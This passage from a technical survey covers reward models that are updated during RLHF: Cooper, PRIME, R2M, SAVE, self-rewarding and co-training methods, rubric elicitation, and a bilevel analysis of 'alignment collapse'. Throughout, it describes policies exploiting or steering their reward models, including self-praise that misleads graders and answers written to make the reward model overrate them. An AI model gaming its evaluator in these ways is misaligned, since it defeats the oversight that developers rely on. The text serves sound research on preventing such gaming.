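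Compared with Math-Verify alone, though, Cooper gained only 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama, differences small enough that they could disappear if the training were repeated. A checker is already hard to exploit, so the reward model can only add credit for correct answers in formats the checker can't parse. This credit probably matters less as training goes on, because a policy rewarded by the checker learns to write in a format the checker can parse.

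The negative examples come from rewriting correct solutions, rather than from solutions that Math-Verify rejected, because only 72% of the 738 solutions it rejected in the test were wrong. Using the rejected solutions would often teach the reward model to penalize correct answers with unusual formatting. However, the reward model is never trained on the policy's actual exploits labelled as wrong, so it has to learn to reject them by training on rewritten solutions that may look quite different.

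The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% during training. The frozen model had started at 89.4%, and the policy still exploited it. Benchmark accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how well a reward model resists exploitation by a policy trained against it.

### PRIME spreads the checker's verdict over the solution

Checking only the final answer gives every token in a solution the same credit. Human labels for each step are more precise but very expensive, and estimating each step's value by sampling takes about ten times as many rollouts. PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), derives step-level rewards from final-answer checks alone.

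PRIME's reward model is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, whose implicit reward $r$ serves as the answer's score. DPO would train it on pairs. PRIME follows *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) and trains it on single answers, with $o = 1$ for a right answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,o \log \sigma(r) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

As in RTO, this reward is a sum over tokens. The running total after $t$ tokens has a useful meaning:

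$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer from that point. It is a kind of forecast of the final score. Each token's reward is $q_t - q_{t-1}$, a form given in *AgentRM* (2025), so a token earns as much as it changes the forecast.

Suppose β is 1, right answers score 0.59 and wrong ones −1.61, and the reference model starts with a 50% chance of finishing correctly. The forecast is then 0. A token that raises the chance to 75% moves the forecast to 0.34 and gets a reward of 0.34, while one that lowers the chance to 25% gets −0.51.

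*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME updates its reward model, $\pi_\phi$, during reinforcement learning. An automatic check marks each sampled answer right or wrong, and PRIME drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. It uses the marks on the remaining answers to update $\pi_\phi$. PRIME then adds the token rewards from $\pi_\phi$ to the marks, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt, and updates the policy.

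Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, PRIME improved on the SFT version by 15.1% on average. It also beat Qwen's instruction-tuned model on seven reasoning benchmarks, using a tenth as much training data. Neither comparison isolates the reward model's effect, because reinforcement learning on the marks alone would also have improved the SFT model.

The correctness marks on final answers are the only new information in PRIME's training loop. Token rewards can help the policy learn faster from these marks, but they don't measure whether the reasoning was sound, because a flawed step that usually comes before a right answer still earns a positive reward.

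The token rewards can also be less reliable than the totals. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the score of the whole answer, while reinforcement learning uses the scores of its parts. According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), token-level implicit rewards can fit their training data well but often generalize poorly. If so, it is important to update them on the current policy's answers, since those answers keep changing.

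PRIME also needs each attempt to be clearly right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this requirement by applying a DPO-style loss to pairs of complete attempts at a task, with the previous policy as the reference model. *AgentRM* trains on single attempts, as PRIME does, but uses a squared-error loss to fit the implicit reward to a graded measure of progress. The requirement therefore comes from PRIME's loss rather than from implicit rewards in general.

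### R2M reads the policy's hidden states

Most chat prompts have no answer that a program can check. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, which are its internal vectors for an answer. In the policy's deeper layers, two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two answers with different labels.

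An ordinary reward model represents an answer as one vector and computes a score from it. R2M adds an attention layer that computes a second vector from the policy's hidden states, then scores a blend of the two. The blend starts out as the original vector alone, and the weight on the second vector increases during training.

After each policy update, R2M labels the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It updates only the attention layer and the scoring layer, which limits the computation needed. No person, checker or other model confirms the labels.

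The loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the usual Bradley-Terry term and 0.3 to a term meant to stop the scores within a group from becoming nearly identical. This second term is the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where the probabilities $p_j$ come from standardizing the scores and applying a softmax. Because the scores are standardized, doubling every gap between them doesn't change the entropy. Minimizing it mainly favours groups in which a single answer stands out. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give an entropy of 0.79, while 0, 0, 1 and 1 give 1.06. If two answers are equally good, this term can therefore magnify an accidental difference between their scores.

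The table shows results with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained on more labelled pairs, then frozen | 30.5 | 67.3 |
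| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, new layers untrained | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating only the scoring layer improved chat scores but lowered summarization scores by more than 8 points. One would expect such mixed results from self-generated labels. R2M improved scores on both tasks, so the hidden states seem to matter.

R2M's reward model also became more accurate. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the original reward model scored 72.3%. Adding the untrained layers lowered accuracy to about 69%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy.

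A gain of 5 or 6 points without new labels is surprising, particularly since training on more labelled pairs helped the policy less. The chat policies may have learned something about preferences during their earlier post-training, and the reward model's rankings, even if imperfect, may have been good enough to train the new layer to extract this information. The extra information would then come from old preference data, through the policy.

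Huang, Xia and colleagues also replaced the hidden states with random noise, which lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.4%. This test is less convincing than it looks because the blend gives the noise increasing weight. Updating only the scoring layer is a fairer comparison.

### SAVE compares answers with an expected score

R2M always treats the best and worst answers in a group as a preference pair, even if both are good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method designed to avoid this. SAVE gives the reward model a second output, $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above $V(x)$ count as good and those below it as bad. If all the answers fall on the same side, SAVE discards the prompt.

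Early in training, SAVE also leaves out answers that score close to $V(x)$. It relaxes this filter as training continues. The remaining answers update the reward model through a contrastive loss. With one good answer $y^+$ and one bad answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - V\big) - \log \sigma\big(V - r(y^-)\big)$$

This pushes the good answer above the expected score and the bad answer below it. When there are several good answers, the full version also pulls their scores toward each other, so it doesn't force a gap between answers of the same quality. A squared-error loss then moves $V(x)$ toward the mean score of the whole group. The policy trains last, on scores from the updated reward model.

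Wang, Wu and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Reward-model training | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on a fixed set of labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest against lowest score | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group mean used in place of $V(x)$ | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
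| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Pairing the highest and lowest scores as R2M does, but without the hidden states, produced almost no gain. SAVE did better, but gained at most 1.3 points. With other reinforcement learning algorithms, its gain ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 points.

$V(x)$ is trained to match the group mean, but the two can filter prompts differently, which may explain the collapse in the fourth row. Unless all answers in a group are tied, some score above the group's mean and others below it, so a group of eight good answers would still be split into good and bad. A learned $V(x)$ can place all eight on the same side, and SAVE then ignores them.

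SAVE adds fresh answers and a more careful rule for deciding when the reward model's own scores are worth learning from, but it adds no outside judgment. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that a policy in training also supplies harder examples, since it moves toward the reward model's errors. Their results partly support this, as freezing the policy removed 0.8 of the 1.3 points gained with Qwen3-4B. But a hard example helps only if its label is right, and SAVE is likely to mislabel answers the reward model overrates.

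They also tested the policies on chat, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| GRPO, frozen reward model | 51.7 | 30.2 |
| PRIME | 43.4 | 22.7 |
| R2M | 52.0 | 32.6 |
| SAVE | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| New policy trained with SAVE's final reward model | 54.2 | 33.9 |

PRIME made the policy worse, which Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute to chat lacking clear right and wrong answers. R2M beat a frozen reward model by only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval. With the Qwen2.5-3B policy, its advantage was 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the original R2M experiments, although the two teams used different reward models and judges.

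Restarting policy training with the finished reward model produced a better policy than training the two together, much as restarting from the SFT model helped in iterated RLHF. The restarted policy had better scores to learn from throughout, but its reward model also stayed fixed during training.

### Why a moving reward disturbs the policy gradient

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analyses this second advantage in a simpler setting, where the reward model is fixed but the reward can still change. The reward model is *generative*: it reads two answers and writes out which is better. Each answer receives a reward of 0.1 for every opponent it beats. The opponents can be either the policy's other answers to the same prompt or a fixed set of *anchors* written in advance by a reference model.

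If the opponents come from the current policy, they get better as it does. An answer that once beat six of eight opponents and earned 0.6 might later beat only three and earn 0.3, though its quality hasn't changed. The reward $r_\theta$ now depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so the gradient of the average reward has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

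The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the second *baseline drift* and argue that it makes the objective shift during training, which increases gradient variance and makes training less stable. With fixed anchors, the second term is zero.

When a policy competes only with itself, its average win rate is always 50%, however good it becomes, so the two terms of its gradient cancel exactly. Training still works because policy-gradient methods such as GRPO calculate only the first term. But the average reward no longer measures whether the policy is improving.

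Updating a reward model has a similar effect, because the same answer can earn different scores before and after an update. The harm depends on what changes. If every answer to a prompt loses 0.3 points, GRPO subtracts the lower mean and the advantages stay the same. But PPO's value model would still predict the old scores, so PPO would temporarily underestimate every answer's advantage.

A change in the ranking is more serious. If two answers score 0.5 and 0.4, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1. If a small update to the reward model then changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.5, the advantages switch to −1 and +1, and the next policy update undoes the last. *Bilevel* methods try to account for the policy's influence on the reward model.

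The experiments only weakly support using fixed anchors. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight answers per prompt, comparing each answer either with fixed anchors or with the other seven. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, anchors did better on AlpacaEval 2.0 (39.4% against 38.7%) and on ArenaHard v2 (11.0% against 9.0%). With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, they did slightly worse on AlpacaEval (35.8% against 36.4%) but better on ArenaHard (9.8% against 8.8%). The anchor runs also used 64 comparisons per prompt instead of 28, so some of their advantage could come from less noisy scores.

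Both versions clearly beat the usual way of using a generative reward model, where the reward is the probability the model assigns to preferring an answer. That method reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval with the larger reward model. Counting wins seems to have mattered more than keeping the opponents fixed.

Fixed anchors also become less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer to a prompt beats all eight anchors, that prompt no longer provides a learning signal for GRPO. Li and Yan found the same weakness in comparisons with a poor reference model. Replacing the anchors from time to time would help, but it would occasionally make the reward jump.

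### How fast should the reward model move?

The methods differ in what they update and in what keeps the reward from drifting:

| Method | Source of correction | When the reward model changes | What limits the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Answer checker | After each policy update | Checked pairs, and a reference answer in the input |
| PRIME | Right-or-wrong marks | On each batch | The marks |
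| R2M | Its own rankings, with the policy's hidden states | After each policy update | Most of the network stays frozen |
| SAVE | Its own scores relative to $V(x)$ | Before each policy update | Early filtering of unclear answers |
| RRC with anchors | None | Never | Fixed opponents |

Four of the five methods update the reward model at every step, whereas OCRM waits for 100,000 training samples. Even with frequent updates, the reward model can change slowly. R2M uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for its reward model on chat and half that on summaries, where it trains on about 20 times as many answers. Hong and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to train Cooper's reward model before reinforcement learning began. Since Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, it would take about 20 of R2M's chat updates to move a parameter as far as one update at $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

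None of these comparisons varies the update frequency while holding the labels and the learning rate fixed, so they can't show whether updating at every step is better than updating at every tenth. The best frequency probably depends on where the labels come from. With a reliable checker, more frequent updates close off exploits sooner. When the labels come from the reward model's own scores, more frequent updates can also entrench its mistakes sooner, and SAVE's $V(x)$ doesn't protect against this because it follows the same scores.

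## Can one model be both the policy and the judge?

R2M and SAVE train a reward model on its own scores but keep it separate from the policy. Self-rewarding training uses one network for both. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them and trains on the resulting preference pairs. This works for a few rounds, but then the grades tend to bunch near the top of the scale, the two answers in each pair become too similar to provide much training signal, and the model rewards its own mistakes. The most effective remedies bring in information from outside the model.

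### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each grading example contained a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote the justifications and scores, but the team kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. The judge therefore started with some human judgment. Each round then went like this:

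1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the model that writes and grades in the next round.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Its grading also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, even though neither round added new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading improves as the model gets better at following instructions, because grading is itself an instruction-following task.

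Some of the gain in win rate may come from longer answers, since the average length more than doubled and these win rates don't adjust for it. The model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes the same weakness in maths in earlier self-rewarding methods and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead.

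### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' pairs contain only answers, so any improvement in grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the model then compares its judgments two at a time and picks the one that follows the grading rules better. Elo ratings based on these comparisons rank the judgments, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. The model trained on both kinds of pair in the first two of four rounds, and only on answer pairs in the last two.

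The method also limits length. It chooses the shortest answer among those scoring close to the highest and rejects the longest among those scoring close to the lowest.

With judge training, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. It reached 35.5% with the same length control but no judge training. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it. The 95% intervals were about two points either way, so that difference could be chance.

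There is less evidence that the judge improved. On 170 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4, the final model agreed with the ranking 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% without judge training and 56.0% for the original Llama model. With so few pairs, the 1.4-point gain over the original model is well within sampling error. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last through the later rounds.

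### Why the grades drift upward

The researchers also had the judge grade answers from the original Llama model at different stages of the judge's training. After two rounds, the average grade had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five. The original model hadn't changed, so the judge had become more lenient.

The comparisons between judgments explain why. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Those preferences became training pairs, which taught the judge to give higher scores. The model also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. When the scores were equal, it picked that one 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

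DPO uses only the ranking of answers, so a judge that added the same amount to every grade would do no harm if grades had no maximum. But grades stop at 5. If two answers deserve 4 and 5 and the judge becomes a point more lenient, both get 5, leaving no preference pair. Averaging 11 grades recovers some of the lost detail. The judge also began to give grades such as 4.75, although it was instructed to use whole numbers, and this helped separate good answers from slightly better ones.

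### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Even a judge with stable standards would see smaller differences between answers over time, because training improves a model's worst answers along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from every round, so the model's own growing leniency can't explain the change. The hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected answers also became more similar.

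This weakens DPO because its update for a pair depends on the difference between two gradients. If the answers are nearly the same, the gradients nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues give the bound

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected answers. They conclude that training collapses as the vectors converge. The bound alone doesn't guarantee this, since $C$ depends on the pair and could grow as the vectors get closer. Training might not stop in any case. Adam enlarges small gradients, so the model could keep taking sizeable steps based on accidents of wording. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement points to a further risk, that pairs with similar hidden vectors can make both answers less probable.

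Wang and colleagues restore the contrast with answers from other versions of the model. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all 14. The best of the current model's seven is the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 is the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these beats the current model's best, it becomes the chosen answer. The current model is then trained with DPO on the improved pairs.

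Each round includes two DPO runs, so the fair comparison is with twice as many ordinary rounds. The AlpacaEval win rates below are adjusted for length:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| With past answers, four rounds | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| With past and future answers, two rounds | 27.9 | 14.6 |

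Most of the improvement comes from the past answers, but its size varies a lot between models. On AlpacaEval, the full method scored 12.5 points higher than self-rewarding with Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 points higher with Llama-3.1-70B, and barely higher with Llama-3.2-3B.

Past answers, like fixed anchors, become less useful as the policy improves, and they don't improve the judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method did significantly better.

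### Counting votes instead of judging

Some self-rewarding methods reward the model without asking it to judge its answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model solves a problem several times, treats its most common final answer as correct, and rewards every solution that reached it. This vote only works when a program can match the final answers, so it suits maths but not essays. A learned judge can grade an essay, but its standards may shift as it trains, whereas the voting rule stays fixed even as the model producing the answers changes.

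*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a still simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer. The next model learns to match the differences between these rewards. If it matched them exactly with β set to 1, each round would square the probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. If there were only two possible answers, one with a probability of 60% would rise to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it was correct.

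Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote among 11 solutions then picks the right answer only about 25% of the time, so most updates reward the wrong one. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that in this two-answer setting, the model's accuracy on a problem tends to 0% if it starts below 50% and to 100% if it starts above. Voting can work better on real problems, because wrong answers often differ from each other. A right answer that appears 40% of the time is still the most common if six wrong answers appear 10% of the time each.

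### Two models that label each other's answers

Co-RL takes the votes from a different model. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each generate 12 solutions to a problem. Each model's most common answer becomes the label for the other's solutions, and GRPO then updates both models. The models share no parameters, and the training uses no true answers.

In Yang and colleagues' two-answer theory, two models that learn at the same rate converge on the right answer whenever their starting probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, only the stronger model would succeed alone, but together both do. With 0.6 and 0.3, the stronger model would still succeed alone, but together both converge on the wrong answer. If all combinations of starting probabilities were equally common, these gains and losses would cancel exactly. Pairing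 therefore helps overall only if the models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Pairing the two models prevented a collapse. Under TTRL, the majority-vote labels became less accurate as training reinforced wrong majority answers, while under Co-RL their accuracy held up. By the end of training, both Co-RL models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than their TTRL counterparts.

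That gap mostly reflects how far TTRL fell. In the main comparison, Co-RL's lead on the same test was only 2.0 points for Qwen and 4.6 for Llama, so the TTRL scores there probably come from before the collapse. Stopping early would avoid most of the damage, but a developer without labelled problems may not know when to stop, because the reward measures agreement with the majority and can keep rising while accuracy falls.

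The table shows averages over seven tests of maths, code and science. Here Co-RL also gave one model in each pair reworded versions of the problems:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Co-RL | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

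Co-RL did slightly better than training with true answers, but this doesn't mean that votes make better labels. All the training problems were maths, but four of the seven tests were not. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with true answers, at 76.8% against 76.4%.

Co-RL trains two models, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with TTRL at the same total budget. They trained both models separately with TTRL and combined their votes on the test problems. The Co-RL pair still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

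The partners need to make different mistakes. At the end of training, the majority votes of two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of problems. Models from different families agreed on 68.4%, and rewording the problems for one of them lowered this to 60.4%. Average accuracy rose with each change.

A weaker partner can also help. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% when Qwen2.5-3B served only as its teacher, and 57.4% when the two trained together.

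### Correcting the judge on checkable tasks

Two models can still share a mistake, and neither has access to the right answer. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), an open model with about a trillion parameters, describes a self-critique reward that uses checkable tasks to correct the judge. For open-ended prompts, the model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria to produce the reward. Moonshot also trains the model on tasks with verifiable rewards, such as maths and code, and keeps updating the judge on the policy's latest answers to them, much as Cooper uses an answer checker to correct a separate reward model.

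This gives the critic a steady supply of judgments that don't depend on its own evaluations. The method assumes that what the critic learns from them carries over to open-ended prompts. That seems plausible for spotting a faulty argument, but less so for judging the tone of a condolence letter.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

Written criteria can also become an optimization target. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, with a weight for each item. A grading model checks the items, and the reward is the total weight of those that apply, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric has items worth 9 and 3 points and a penalty of 4, an answer that meets only the 9-point item and incurs the penalty gets (9 − 4)/(9 + 3), or about 0.42.

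A fixed rubric can't cover every trick. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of answers that often mislead graders by praising themselves, for instance by saying that the advice to follow is the most relevant.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore add criteria during training. At each step, another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the initial or previous policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed. These are added to the human-written criteria before GRPO updates the policy.

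They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of reward:

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| One overall grade from o3-mini | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
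| The same, plus criteria drawn from pairs | 54.0–55.0 | 30.4–31.5 | 55.7–56.5 |

Each cell in the last row has two figures, one for each choice of comparison policy. Both choices did better than criteria drawn from single answers on all three measures, so the comparison itself seems to help. However, the gains look much smaller after adjusting for length. Human-written criteria raised the raw win rate by 16.4 points but slightly lowered the adjusted one, which suggests that the policy mostly learned to write longer answers. Criteria drawn from pairs raised the adjusted win rate by only 2 to 3 points over the untrained model.

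Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the policy gradient is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights and that the grader applies them correctly. It therefore supports adding true criteria but doesn't cover the effect of adding a bad one.

Research reports are harder to grade because the grader may not know whether their claims are true. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) address this in *DR Tulu*, which describes an 8-billion-parameter research agent. Before training, they search the web for each question and have a language model use the results to write grading criteria that apply throughout training. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers to a question, along with everything the policy found in its searches, and writes more criteria. Some reward useful facts that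 one of the answers uncovered. Others penalize tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The criteria can therefore draw on search results from several attempts at the question, while the policy writes each answer using only the results from that attempt.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains on individual benchmarks ranging from 6.4 to 16.0 points. This stage also used separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evolving criteria alone.

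To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues drop any new criterion on which all the current answers get the same grade. Of the rest, they keep those whose grades have the highest standard deviation. This suits GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. But a criterion that splits eight answers evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that catches a serious error in a single answer has 0.33, so a criterion about taste can displace one that catches a rare but important fault. And if every answer copies its sources, they all get the same grade on the criterion against copying, so it is dropped.

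## Can the policy steer the reward model that learns from it?

When a reward model learns from the policy's answers, those answers affect the policy's future scores. Standard training ignores this influence. A 2026 method that accounts for it did better in small tests, though mainly when it had access to the true preferences. Accounting for the influence alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a policy can also raise its future scores by making the reward model score answers too highly.

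### A leader and a follower

Game theorists call this kind of interaction a *Stackelberg game*. A leader moves first and a follower responds, so the leader can choose its move with the response in mind. In optimization, the same structure is called a bilevel problem.

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) treat the policy as the leader. Its parameters $\theta$ determine which answers exist. The reward model then fits the labels on those answers, which gives it the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$. The policy's full objective is

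$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the usual objective, except that changing the policy now also changes the reward. If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the objective with the reward model held at $\phi$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

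The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which methods such as PPO estimate. The second is *parameter steering*, the effect that the policy's answers have on its average score by changing the reward model's future parameters. The baseline drift in RRC came from a similar extra term, but there the reward model was fixed and only the opponents changed.

To calculate the steering part, one needs to know how each answer would move the reward model. An *influence function* measures this as the change in the fitted parameters when one training example gets slightly more weight. Gauthier and colleagues start with a simplified case in which labellers report an answer's true value $U(y)$ and the reward model minimizes half the squared error. The influence of an answer is then

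$$\mathcal{I}(y) = -\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(y)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the reward model's loss. The steering part turns out to be a policy gradient too, with its own reward. Adding the two parts gives the *effective reward*

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(y) \big\rangle, \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r(y)\big]$$

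An answer earns a bonus if training on it would raise the reward model's average score for the policy's answers, and a penalty if it would lower that average.

When training leaves out the second term, the policy can move toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those answers can fail to make it accurate again. Gauthier and colleagues call this outcome *alignment collapse*. Retraining with accurate labels tends to lower the overrated scores, but by then the policy may have moved on to other answers that the reward model also overrates.

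### Foresight can reward generosity

Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that maximizes the effective reward as naturally self-correcting, because it discounts overrated answers and favours underrated ones. But they also read the formula as giving an answer a bonus if writing it pushes the reward model toward overrating it.

A made-up example shows that this can go badly wrong even with perfect labels. Suppose the policy can write a polite answer worth 1 or a rude answer worth −9. The reward model has a single parameter $w$ and scores the polite answer at $w$ and the rude one at $-w$. If all the answers are polite, it learns $w = 1$. Rude answers teach it that politeness matters more, which increases the score of the polite ones:

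| Share of rude answers | Learned $w$ | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.44 | 0.00 |
| 18.75% | 2.5 | 1.56 | −0.88 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes $F$ writes rude answers 18.75% of the time. Ordinary training does better here. It treats $w$ as fixed and positive, so it makes polite answers more common.

In the second row, the rude answer scores −1.8, so the reward model overrates it by 7.2 points. Correcting that error would increase $w$, which would raise the average score because most answers are polite. The rude answer therefore gets a steering bonus of 5.76 and an effective reward of 3.96, compared with 1.16 for the polite answer.

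Accurate labels rule this out if the reward model can fit every answer the policy writes, because the learned and true rewards then agree on those answers and $F$ is the true objective.

A weaker condition is also enough. Suppose the reward model adds a trainable constant $b$ to every score. At the best $b$, the derivative of the squared error is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[U(y)\big]$$

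The reward model can still score individual answers wrongly, but its errors cancel on average, so the policy can't raise its average learned score without raising its average true value. This holds only if the reward model is fully retrained on the current policy's answers, with no penalty on the size of $b$. If the training data also include old answers, the errors cancel over the whole mixture but not necessarily over the new answers.

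Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, and the constant offers no such protection there because it cancels in every comparison. Suppose labellers compare each answer with a fixed neutral one, which is worth 0 and always scores 0. Let the polite answer be worth 0.5 and the rude one −9. If the policy writes only polite answers, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gives them an average score of 0.50. If 10% of the answers are rude, the average score rises to 0.53, while the average true value falls from 0.50 to −0.45. The incentive to write rude answers is weaker than with squared error, because a preference probability can't exceed 100% however bad the rude answer is.

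All of this assumes accurate labels. If labellers overrate flattery, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will overrate it too, and foresight gives the policy no incentive to avoid flattery. An answer checker like Cooper's is harder to exploit, but it only works on tasks whose answers it can check.

### The practical correction is a different one

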